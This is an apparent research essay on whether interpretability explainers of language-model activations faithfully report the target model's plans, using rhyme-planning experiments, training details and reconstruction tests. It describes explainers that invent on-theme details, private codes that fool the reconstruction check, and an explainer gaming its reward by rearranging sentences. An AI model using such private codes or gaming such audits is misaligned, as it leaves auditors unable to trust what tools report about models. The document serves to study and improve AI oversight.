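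A probe's accuracy also depends on its position in the response. When Dong and colleagues moved their probes along the response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They attribute the late rise to accumulated context, so it isn't evidence of planning. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on making models follow instructions about length, treats a probe at the first generated token as a test of planning and a probe at the last token as a test of whether the model has kept count. The count is already present from the second layer. Even at the first token, though, a probe may be detecting a length requested in the prompt.

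Dong and colleagues generated all their responses by always picking the model's most probable token, so the prompt and the weights completely determined each response. Models normally draw tokens at random, so different responses to one prompt can start from the same activation, and no probe can tell which of them will follow. The activation can hold, at most, the probability of each response. Likewise, at the line break in the couplet, a model may favour "rabbit" without being certain to write it.

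### Rhymes at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku more directly by tracing which learned components influenced one another as the model wrote. In the couplet about the carrot, components for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, six tokens before the model predicted "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later followed up this work with the NLA.

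Finding active components would not by itself rule out the problem from the brain recordings, because "grab it" and a carrot might activate the component for "rabbit" through simple association, without any effect on the second line. But when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the component for "habit", the words leading up to the rhyme changed, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). The news site The Decoder likewise reported that the model wrote an entirely different poem when the researchers altered its target words.

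These interventions leave the first line unchanged, so a difference in the past text can't explain the effect. If the words leading up to the rhyme change with it, the model is using the expected ending to choose them. A model that merely had a rhyme ready for the end of the line could write the same words up to that point whatever the rhyme was.

Other models handle rhyme differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the same first line to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The paper checked each prediction in that completion and found no set of components that met both of its criteria for planning. Steering against "habit" did not change the earlier words either. An explainer that reported a plan to write "habit" at this line break would have predicted the word correctly but, based on this analysis,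 misreported the model's computation.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces a similar process in Qwen-3 14B, a larger open model. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the model starts the second line with little planning. As it approaches the end of that line, components that detect this position become active, direct attention back to the end of the first line, and carry over the information that the next word should rhyme with "-ayed". So at the line break, the first line's sound is available for later use, but the model has apparently not yet chosen a word.

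This makes results from rhyme probes hard to interpret. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes linear probes that predict the second line's rhyme from activations in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The probes did well at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but much worse within the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, the line break's advantage grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

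The drop within the second line can't be explained by how much the text reveals about the rhyme. The later positions come after all the text that precedes the line break, plus a few more words, so a perfect reader of the text would predict the rhyme at least as well there. The probes must be finding something that the model keeps at the line break in particular. But that could be just the sound of "stayed", from which a probe can learn to predict a set of likely rhymes. The paper accordingly calls these representations "planning-compatible", and a probe can't establish much more than that.

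*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive about small models. It measures how early in the line a model's rhyming mechanism starts to affect its predictions, how strong the effect is, and whether the mechanism promotes words that lead towards the right rhyme family. By these measures, even the smallest models tested show some planning, though less than larger ones.

The disagreement with the Gemma-2-2B result is partly about what counts as planning. A weak influence on the words before the rhyme counts in one analysis but may not meet the criteria of the other. The Gemma search was also limited to components learned by a particular set of sparse autoencoders, so it may have missed a plan that those components don't capture.

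### Where a stored forecast is well supported

Activations most clearly hold information about later text when the model needs that information to choose the next token well. In a controlled comparison, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation over a prompt into a short code and estimated how much information the code shared with each later token. In text from a formal grammar, where local rules largely determine what comes next, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. In path-finding problems, it stayed comparatively informative about tokens further along. The first step on a path is correct only if the rest of the path reaches the goal, so it helps to work out the later steps before writing the first.

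Rhymed verse has a similar requirement if the line is to lead naturally to its last word. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the interventions provide good evidence that activations at the line break store a forecast. We can reasonably expect the same in larger Claude models, since planning seems to increase with size, but the Qwen-3 14B result is a reason not to assume it for any particular model. There is also fairly good evidence that activations at the end of a multiple-choice prompt hold a forecast of the answer. For names and stock phrases, the evidence supports a forecast of a few tokens.

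The evidence that models prepare for later text is much weaker for ordinary prose. A model can write "The committee met on" without having computed how the paragraph will end, and the experiments on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 suggest that most of the useful information in prose consists of breadcrumbs, features computed for the next token that also help predict later ones. Code may be an exception, because Rofin and colleagues found that components related to programming and formal structure were unusually common among those with a very high Q. But they were also common among those with a very low Q, so code does not always involve preparation.

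Future Lens found later tokens most readable halfway through GPT-J. Dong and colleagues found that length and number of steps were most readable in the middle layers, and the choice of animal or option in later ones. Anthropic's NLAs read a layer about two-thirds of the way through, so they are reasonably placed to find forecasts. Token position is a bigger concern, because auditors can request an explanation at any token, but the best evidence comes from a few positions, such as the end of a line or prompt. In the middle of an ordinary sentence, a forecast that reaches beyond the next few words is more likely to be the explainer's own guess.

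## How training teaches the explainer to predict text

Explainers also predict the coming text at those positions because they are trained to. An NLA learns to do this from example descriptions that include another language model's guesses about what comes next. Activation oracles are trained directly to predict the coming text.

### A copy that cannot yet read activations

The AV starts as a copy of the target model or, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, often of an earlier snapshot of it. It therefore has a language prior before any training on activations, and no later step is designed to remove that prior.

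The AV starts as a copy of a language model that was not trained to read activations. It receives the activation in place of one token's input vector, a position where an ordinary language model never receives a vector from its own later layers. Untrained copies wrote nonsense. In some early experiments that began with reinforcement learning, the text degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore added the warm start, a round of supervised training on finished examples. NLAs write readable English because of this step, since good reconstruction did not require readable text.

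### A prompt that asks for forecasts

To make the examples, the researchers cut snippets of text at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token. They then gave Claude Opus 4.5 the text, but not the activation, and asked it to describe the text up to that point.

The prompt explains that a language model needs to predict what comes after the snippet. It asks for the four or five features that matter most for this prediction, focusing on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. It also tells Opus 4.5 to:

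- put the features most important for predicting the next tokens first
- track which tokens the model expects, along with the patterns behind those expectations
- use words such as "often" and "typically" where the model would be uncertain
- use the last feature to describe the very end of the text and what it implies.

Most of the prompt's sample features are also predictions about the coming text. In one, a list introduced as having three items has only two so far, so a third must follow. In another, a thesis statement has just ended, so the reader can expect evidence or a counterargument.

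Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". They wanted the AV to start with something close to its eventual task, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they took most of the snippets from ordinary text, which has no assistant whose thoughts Opus 4.5 might try to guess. This may reduce invented motives, but it doesn't reduce guesses about the next words, because language models are very good at continuing ordinary text.

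In the published example, a passage of Korean history breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote in its description that "Joseon Dynasty" must complete the name, and predicted an account of a cabinet meeting, probably with quoted dialogue. Anyone who had read the passage could sensibly guess the same, but Opus 4.5 had no access to the target's internal state, so it could not report the target's own predictions.

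The explanation of the couplet has the same form. It describes the final token last and introduces possible endings with "likely" or "possibly". The AV's own prompt specifies only four or five snippets describing the "semantic content" of the vector and doesn't mention prediction. The forecasts come from the warm start, and the researchers note that the style of Opus 4.5's descriptions persists through the rest of training.

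We should therefore expect the AV to write a forecast at almost any position, including positions where the target has computed nothing beyond the next word. This means the presence of a forecast is no evidence that the target was planning. Only the forecast's content can be evidence, such as the AV writing "rabbit" rather than some other animal.

### Learning to write what Opus 4.5 would have written

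In the warm start, the AV trains on pairs of an activation h and a description s. It learns to give high probability to each token of the description, which means minimizing

warm-start loss = −Σ_t log AV(s_t | h, s_1, …, s_{t−1})

Suppose a description states that the next line will probably end on "rabbit". The AV can lower its loss either by detecting the target's plan in h or by recovering the carrot and "grab it" from h and working out what Opus 4.5 would have guessed. The loss doesn't depend on which method the AV uses, and the second is closer to how Opus 4.5 produced the description. If the target expected "habit" while Opus 4.5 wrote "rabbit", an AV that correctly reported the target's expectation would have a higher loss than one that guessed what Opus 4.5 would write.

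This training may also encourage the AV to invent details. Opus 4.5 could quote any name or phrase from the text, but the activation may not contain it. The AV must still predict the quotation, so it learns what sort of name or phrase would fit. When it later writes explanations by sampling, it will fill in such a detail whether or not the activation supplied one. The white jacket in the couplet's explanation could have arisen this way.

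But the AV does learn to use the activation. The researchers trained AVs on correct pairs and on pairs with randomized descriptions to decide how strongly to scale the activation before inserting it. An AV trained on randomized pairs can learn only what descriptions look like in general. They chose the scale at which training on correct pairs lowered the loss most compared with training on randomized pairs. An AV that ignored the activation would show no difference, but one that recovered the gist and guessed the rest could show a large one.

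The AR trains on the same pairs, but predicts the activation from the description. The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. It also provides much of the AV's ability to identify basic properties of a text. On one set of classification tasks, later training raised the Opus 4.6 NLA's score only from 83% to 86%.

### The loss and the two updates

Opus 4.5's descriptions are no longer needed after the warm start. The AV now writes an explanation z of each activation h, and the AR rebuilds the activation from z. The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and train both models to minimize the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

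L = E_h E_{z ~ AV(·|h)} [ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

FVE compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ E_h [ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

The two models need different updates. The AR consists of the target's layers up to the one under study, followed by a learned linear map with an offset. Its error changes smoothly with its weights θ, so each step is ordinary regression with a step size η:

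θ ← θ − η ∇_θ ‖h − AR_θ(z)‖²

The AV's output is a string of sampled words, which breaks that smooth connection, so the AV learns by reinforcement learning. For NLAs on open models, the researchers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization. The AV writes several explanations of the same activation, the AR's error determines the reward r_i of each, and the algorithm compares them:

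advantage of explanation i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update raises the probability of the tokens in explanations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other explanations. Both updates use the same batch of explanations, and the AR's weights stay fixed while it scores them.

The simplest reward is the negative squared error. In practice, according to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, it is the negative logarithm of that error, combined with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If β is the strength of the penalty, the AV is trained to maximize, on average,

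−log ‖h − AR(z)‖² − β · KL(AV now ‖ AV after the warm start)

With the logarithm, halving the error always raises the reward by the same amount, whether the error falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.4 to 0.2. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found in informal experiments that training without the logarithm was slower but produced clearer writing at the same FVE.

The KL penalty helps to keep explanations fluent, but it also helps to preserve the AV's habit of predicting text. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty compares the AV's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. By then the AV has learned to write "likely continues with", so dropping such phrases increases the penalty, and training favours dropping them only if reconstruction improves enough to outweigh the increase. Chalnev's version of the method measures the divergence from the original language model, which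 is given the explanation but no activation. This pushes the explainer directly towards what a language model would write without the activation.

The main reward depends on reconstruction. If the activation at the line break contains a trace of "rabbit", putting the word in the explanation should help the AR rebuild that trace. This is a good reason to expect some forecasts to reflect the activation. But the AV gets the same reward whether it found the trace or guessed the word from the gist, so reinforcement learning can improve its guessing as well as its reading of the activation.

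### Oracles practise on the surrounding text

Activation oracles learn entirely from supervised examples, and in most of these the task is to predict the surrounding text. In the mix that Karvonen and colleagues used, about 600,000 of roughly one million examples train the oracle to predict words before or after a position. The answers are already in the text, so researchers can make many such examples without writing labels.

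When the task is to predict the following words, the correct answer is what the text's author wrote, which may differ from what the target predicted. If the target predicted "habit" and the poet wrote "rabbit", an oracle that reported "habit" would have a higher loss than one that inferred "rabbit" from the gist. Training therefore rewards the oracle for correcting the target's prediction whenever it can.

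Predicting the preceding words trains the oracle in text inversion. Together, the two tasks teach it both steps of guessing from the gist.

The answers in the other examples are also based on text. For questions about behaviour, a model with access to the target's instructions writes the answers. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several clues about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' demographics might infer "Irish" from those clues itself.

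Behavior learned early in training can also persist after later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles to reproduce between one and fifty preceding tokens, then fine-tuned them to answer questions. On one test, oracles trained on two or three million sequences in the first stage produced attempts at the preceding text instead of answering the question. The question-answering data were narrow, so better fine-tuning might have prevented this.

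Chalnev's explainer, which was also first trained on questions and on predicting nearby tokens, shows that an explainer can write what it generally expects instead of information present in the activations. Given activations from Qwen3-8B at the end of prompts such as "4 * 7 =", the explainer named none of the 50 two-digit answers correctly. It mostly wrote numbers such as 5, 10, 12 and 15, whatever the problem. Yet a linear probe at the same position identified the first digit every time, so the target had computed at least part of its answer.

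Chalnev suspects that reconstruction training reinforces whatever the explainer does at the start. If it starts by guessing the original text, the part that rebuilds activations learns to work from such guesses, and training then rewards the explainer for making more of them.

### Altering the warm start

Zhang and Turner, whose experiments Denamganaï summarizes, tested how much the descriptions Claude writes for the warm start matter. They trained NLAs on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only these descriptions. They used Anthropic's code with a fifth of the usual number of documents. With ordinary descriptions, the NLA reached an FVE of 0.70.

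In one run, every warm-start description ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the AV reliably added this sentence to its explanations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Explanations were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help the AR tell activations apart, so the AV got a higher reward by using those tokens for something that varied with the activation.

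They then asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. One description, for example, compared the momentum of a list to the city's merchant networks. This was harder to remove, but only 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 iterations, and 0.6% did after 200. At the end of training, 2 explanations in 1,000 still mentioned Carthage, one of them in a reference to Carthage College, and neither expressed any affection for the city.

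The KL penalty therefore does little to preserve text that doesn't help reconstruction. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasts, which take up a good part of an explanation. If they were as useless for reconstruction as the Carthage sentence, reinforcement learning would probably have removed them. But forecasts, unlike that sentence, change with the text. Even if the AV generated "a hungry, hopping rabbit" from the topic alone, the phrase would still carry information the AR could use, namely that the topic was comic verse about an animal, and that could be enough for training to keep it.

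The harshest test used deliberately false descriptions. Claude was told to identify the important features of each snippet and then write nonsense related to them. One snippet advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off at the word "wheat". Claude invented an unfinished list of seven grains and predicted that "barley" would come next. Claude sometimes included a true statement, and it almost always quoted the final words correctly.

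The table also includes two shorter experiments, in which the warm start used only the last paragraph of each description or only a quotation from the text.

| Warm-start text | FVE of the AR on that text, after the warm start | FVE of the whole NLA, after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
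| Deliberately false descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |
| Last paragraph of each description | – | 0.67 | – |
| The last 64 tokens of the text | 0.81 | 0.67 | – |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text, with partial credit, across 1,000 new snippets. The false start initially put the AR far behind, and reinforcement learning closed most of that gap without making the explanations much truer. The ordinary NLA's explanations became less true as its reconstructions improved.

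These percentages provide little direct evidence about forecasts, because Zhang and Turner told the judge to skip claims whose truth it could not determine. Their example of a snippet about exercise equipment, which breaks off mid-word at "manual exer", is more useful. The ordinary NLA described the snippet as marketing for equipment for elderly and disabled people, and the NLA with the false start called it a book, but both gave "exer" as the final token and suggested "exercise" as its completion.

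That forecast is almost certainly right, and the target almost certainly made it too. But any language model that recovers those four letters and the topic can complete the word, so an NLA can forecast correctly even if it gets nearly everything else wrong.

### An NLA that only quotes

One of the two researchers later ran a quick experiment in which the warm start taught the AV to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of writing descriptions. The AR could rebuild activations very well from the exact tokens, but the AV was bad at producing them. After the warm start, the two together had an FVE of only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for a new ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning, the quoting NLA reached 0.67, about the same as the ordinary one.

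The explainer's explanations had become imitations of the text. For a passage about paleo recipes, it wrote about a paleo cookbook and ended on "macaron", the passage's last token. For a quotation from Aristophanes about learning from enemies, it wrote about friendship in a similarly antique style. It got the theme wrong but repeated the closing phrase, "it will be better for".

The researcher had not examined the experiment thoroughly and expressed low confidence in the results. If they hold up, an NLA can reconstruct activations well without explicit statements about the coming text. Two AVs earned much the same reward, although one discussed what would probably come next and the other wrote pastiche, a difference that came from the warm start. The pastiche might still convey some of the target's predictions indirectly, since a passage about a paleo cookbook also suggests which words will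 follow.

### Invention that stays on theme

Reinforcement learning removes text that is the same for every activation, along with most embellishments that add too little for their length. But it leaves many false details that fit the subject.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for Qwen. The text stated that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly said that the text was about someone's real name, but the names it gave were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. It also said that the clause "requires a period or continuation". Claude's warm-start descriptions teach the explainer to make predictions in this style.

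Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and tracked an index that combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects. The index rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in their Claude NLAs. The studies used different models and judges, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Lek and colleagues gave their judge only the text before the activation, so it may have counted some correct predictions of later text as unsupported.

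The explanations nevertheless became more informative during the same training. A separate model that read only the explanations got better at distinguishing closely related texts, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. An AV can therefore learn to convey more about the text while inventing more. A false name still carries the information that the text concerns a person's name, and perhaps something about how that name is spelled. Similarly, an invented line about a greedy rabbit can help the AR rebuild an activation that represents only a carrot, a rhyme and a joke.

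## What a good reconstruction score shows

An NLA can rebuild an activation closely from an explanation full of invented details, so a good score doesn't show that the details are true. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained for three Claude models reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. At an FVE of 0.7, the average squared error is 30% of what it would be if the AR always output the mean activation.

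A model's forecast of the coming text may account for very little of the variance in its activations. Suppose, for illustration, that the trace of a coming rhyme accounts for 2%. An NLA that rebuilt everything except the rhyme would score 0.98. An NLA that scored 0.7 would leave 30% of the variance unexplained, fifteen times the rhyme's share, so we couldn't tell from the score whether its explanation captured the rhyme.

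FVE is also a poor guide for comparing NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations conveyed known information. This result is hard to interpret because the target models differ. The NLA that started from deliberately false descriptions allows a cleaner comparison because it had the same target as the ordinary NLA. It nearly matched the ordinary NLA's FVE but made far fewer plausible claims.

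### Why a false forecast should lower the score

There is still a reasonable argument for trusting the score. Suppose the AV writes that the next line will end on "rabbit" when the activation contains a trace of "habit". The AR turns that sentence into a vector with some "rabbit" in it, which moves the vector further from the activation and lowers the AV's reward. Over training, the AV should learn to leave out such forecasts. If this worked, the forecasts that remained would usually be faithful, even where the AV had guessed them.

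But the reward depends on the explanation as a whole. As Denamganaï points out, training compares each reconstruction with a single activation and does not require the explanation to rule out competing accounts of that activation. An explanation that gets the topic and the last few words right can therefore score well even if it includes a false forecast.

The AR also adapts to patterns in the AV's explanations, so a false prediction of the coming text can improve the reconstruction if it fits the theme. For example, an invented line about a greedy rabbit might improve it.

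Finally, the AR can make the forecast itself. Since its layers come from the target, it can run much of the computation that the target ran on the original text. Given a description that mentions a carrot, "grab it" and a line break, it may arrive at "rabbit" even if the AV doesn't predict it. The AR of the NLA that only quotes could rebuild activations very well from the text's last tokens, without being given any forecast. The AR had computed any forecasts in that reconstruction from the past text. So including a true forecast in an explanation may not improve the score.

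### Finding one activation among a thousand

Denamganaï recounts Chalnev's test of whether a description identifies the activation it came from. The explainer described each of 1,000 activations, and a second model rebuilt an activation from each description. In 95.7% of cases, the rebuilt activation was closer to the original than to any of the other 999. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the two models worked together, not as a sign that the descriptions were good. Linear probes classified the same activations more accurately than the descriptions did.

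Picking one item out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The topic, style and last word of a text can supply that much information, so an explainer can pass without reading the model's forecast of the coming text. A harder test would use a pool of nearly identical texts that the model continues in different ways. Topic and style would then help little, and the explanation would have to include whatever distinguishes one continuation from another.

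Denamganaï also reports a result from Audrey Anurin, who gave explanations from one model's AV to another model's AR. The explanations remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by the equivalent of losing roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of the reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the preceding text. We would expect this result if most of the useful content is about the text, which both models can represent, and only a smaller part is specific to one target.

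### Accuracy, deletion and repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the verifiable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations and judge each one against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about themes (for example, that it concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty), 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention.

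These figures cover only claims about existing text. They suggest that we should trust a forecast of the general subject more than a suggested line of verse. But they don't help us tell whether a forecast reports the model's computation or the explainer's guess, because an explainer that gets themes right and details wrong could guess the next subject from the gist.

The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends held on average but were noisy within individual texts, so the researchers consider the AR a weak check on any single claim.

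They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Checking for recurrence helps catch details that the AV makes up anew each time. It helps less with forecasts, because the gist of the text hardly changes over ten tokens, so an explainer guessing from the gist would keep making the same guess.

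Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, used a stricter test. Instead of deleting a claim, Dingeto changed it to a false alternative and left the rest of the explanation alone. The score was

r = (cosine similarity of the rebuilt and the original activation − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

where the floor is the average similarity between a reconstruction and an unrelated activation. A claim counts as grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold. On a publicly available NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, explanations had an average r of 0.84. Yet of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, and 1.6% at a threshold of 0.10.

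Dingeto calls these figures lower bounds, because the test also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to encode the topic. But the grounded share looked about seven times larger with one language model that Dingeto tried as an editor, because that model often rewrote more than the intended claim. The same problem could affect any deletion test in which removing a claim also removes some of its context.

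### Plain English and private codes

A high score could also come from a hidden code, in which the AV and AR use words with meanings that no reader would guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by paraphrasing explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs before passing them to the AR. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

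Two other rewrites, summarizing an explanation in two or three sentences and removing its contradictions, substantially lowered the reconstruction score. The researchers expected this because both remove information. But at least one of two contradictory claims is false, so the drop after removing contradictions suggests that some false claims help the AR.

Dingeto ran similar tests on the Qwen NLA:

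| Change to the explanation | Score r |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.70 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The score depends mainly on the meaning of the content words. Denamganaï reached a similar conclusion with an NLA for the same family of models. When an outside model rewrote an explanation, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as when Denamganaï substituted a different activation's explanation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. About one rewrite in twenty moved it more than 25% as far, and there was no way to tell from the wording which ones would.

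These tests can detect a code that depends on odd wording, but they may miss one that uses ordinary false statements, because a paraphrase keeps the statement. Dingeto found codes of this second kind in small models trained on stories from a template. In each story, a character's name, location and possession appear before the position that the NLA explains. The character's next activity and the ending come afterwards, and the template picks each at random from eight options, so the activation can't contain any information about them.

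In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she goes on to juggle and find a bead. The explanation placed her at a market with a mirror and predicted that she would paint and find a shell, yet its reconstruction score was 0.94. Changing "paint" to another activity lowered the score by 0.14, more than changing any other claim. The reconstruction depended on a forecast that was false and that the target could not have made.

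Dingeto identified the codes by switching to a second AR that was not trained on any of this AV's explanations. The share of grounded claims in the affected parts of the explanations fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims stayed grounded. So if a forecast affects the original AR's reconstruction, that is only weak evidence that the target made the forecast, unless it also affects an independent AR's reconstruction.

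Another NLA, trained on a modified target, made a lucky forecast in these stories. It correctly predicted that Mia would juggle, but changing the word made no difference to its score. Each of the two NLAs made 800 claims about the activity or the ending, and one got 102 right and the other 94. Random guessing would get about 100 right.

### The last paragraph

A typical explanation from an open-model NLA has three paragraphs, and the last is about the final token. Researchers found that removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing both of the others barely affected it. This fits the earlier result that an NLA trained only on last paragraphs scored almost as well as the ordinary version.

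Forecasts also tend to be in the last paragraph, because the warm-start prompt asked Claude to end with the last token and what it implies. In the couplet's explanation, the last paragraph contains both the supposed final token and four possible continuations, and either could account for the paragraph's importance to the score.

The quoted token probably does most of the work. The deliberately false descriptions usually had the final words right and the prediction wrong, yet starting from them barely lowered the final score. A more direct test would give the AR several versions of the last paragraph for the same activation:

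- the quoted token and the forecast
- the quoted token alone
- the forecast alone
- the quoted token with a different forecast that fits the text equally well, such as "habit" in place of "rabbit".

The difference between the first two versions measures what the forecast adds once the AR has the token. If it adds nothing, the activation may hold no forecast, or the AR may have inferred the forecast from the token and the other paragraphs. The last version is more informative because it changes only the predicted word, not the paragraph's length or style. Researchers could run this test on many texts where the target's continuation is known but the gist makes neither word more likely. If an independent AR consistently rebuilt the activation better from the word that the target went on to write, the activation would have to contain something about that word. The AV might still have guessed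 it, but the forecast would be faithful.

### Identification against discrimination

Denamganaï ran a test of this general form on claims about the existing text. The experiment used conversations between users and a chatbot, activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a publicly available NLA. To score any account c of an activation h, Denamganaï passed it to the AR and measured the cosine similarity between the result and the activation:

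score(c, h) = cos(AR(c), h)

For each of 40 conversations, the AV's own explanation scored higher than all eight explanations of activations from other conversations (320 comparisons in total). Denamganaï calls this identification.

In the second part, an outside model altered one claim in the AV's explanation, such as changing the topic of the user's question from trademark compliance to copyright compliance. Between 96% and 98% of the words stayed the same. The original explanation now won only 60.2% of comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7% over 35 conversations. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes the 50% expected by chance. The NLA barely had this second ability, which Denamganaï calls discrimination.

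The geometry helps to explain why. The AR's reconstructions were already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing one word moved a reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly at right angles to the existing error. For an exact right angle,

cos(new error) = cos(old error) × cos(shift)

which makes the new error less than 0.06 degrees larger than the old one. A true explanation in slightly different words increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about thirty times as much as a false claim in nearly the same words. An explanation from another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees.

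The 60.2% may reflect a weak signal of truth. When Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without making sure the claim became false, the original won 48% to 51% of comparisons. But the margins of error overlap.

The test treats the AV's original explanation as true, but most specific claims from NLAs for Qwen models are false. If the AV had invented the trademark question, changing it to copyright would replace one false claim with another, and truth would give the AR no basis for choosing between them. Comparisons like this would pull the result towards 50% even if the AR could tell true claims from false ones. In other respects the test favours the NLA, because the AR does the judging, and it was trained with the AV and has access to the activation, which a human reader does not.

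All the altered claims were about the conversation, so the experiment did not test claims about the target's plans or predictions. A forecast might leave a stronger trace in the activation than a detail from earlier in the text, since the target has to predict the next token, but it might also leave a weaker one. Still, an AR whose score hardly changes when "trademark" is replaced with "copyright" gives us little reason to trust its score to distinguish "rabbit" from "habit".

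### Identifying is not describing

Šekrst and Geld argue that better experiments would not fully solve the problem, because reconstruction is the wrong kind of test. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first identifies a state by the words it is active on, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes its role, that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The AR may be able to reconstruct the state without the second part. Replacing that part with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

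They interpret Anthropic's deletion test in the same way. In that test, false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. If the score measured truth, a false claim should get no credit for being close to the subject. True claims may have helped most simply because they tend to be closest to the text's content.

This argument is strongest for claims about purpose, such as that the model wants to mislead a grader. A forecast is partly different because it names a word, and a word can affect the activation in a way that the AR can reconstruct. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing such a word can change the reconstruction, but note that this shows only which region of activation space the word picks out. In the couplet, a good match for "rabbit" could support the claim that the activation contains something related to rabbits, but it would not show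 that the target plans to end the line with that word.

They propose that NLAs report the two kinds of claim in separate fields, so readers can see which of them the score supports. They also propose that auditors edit each descriptive claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the claim should be labeled unverified. If it does, auditors can test the claim further by steering the target.

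### Training the explainer to tell claims apart

Denamganaï suggests adding a discriminative term to the training objective, which would compare a true account with false rivals. A standard form is

loss = max(0, γ − score of the true account + highest score of any rival)

The loss is zero only when the true account beats every rival by at least the margin γ. The AR's output may already contain the information needed to tell them apart. A small classifier trained on that output separated original explanations from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for cosine similarity. Denamganaï had not yet tried the classifier on the rivals with one false claim.

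Researchers can check a claim about trademarks against the conversation, but it is harder to tell which account of the target model's forecast is true, because that forecast is what they are trying to find out. If they used the text that actually followed as the answer, the term would reward the explainer for guessing that text as much as for reading the activations correctly.

Dingeto also tried to improve the explainer by selecting or rewarding explanations whose clauses affected the reconstruction. The measured reward improved, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit did not change beyond the margin of error. The AV had mostly learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, which changed the units that the reward counted.

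### Training the target instead

Dingeto's alternative is to change the target model so that chosen information is easy to read from its activations. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers, or heads, to the target during training. Each head must recover some designated content from the activation, such as whether a certain word occurred in the recent text. The target trains on

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the heads

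where w sets how much the heads matter. Afterwards, Dingeto discards the heads and fits new linear probes, in case the target and the heads had developed a code of their own.

In the template stories, the new probes recovered all the designated content, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. NLAs trained on these targets stated the content correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared in all five runs. The heads never recovered the activity or the ending, which the activation couldn't contain.

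Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a small open model, with 64 designated words. Several of the results use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Measure | Ordinary training | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of new probes for the designated words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
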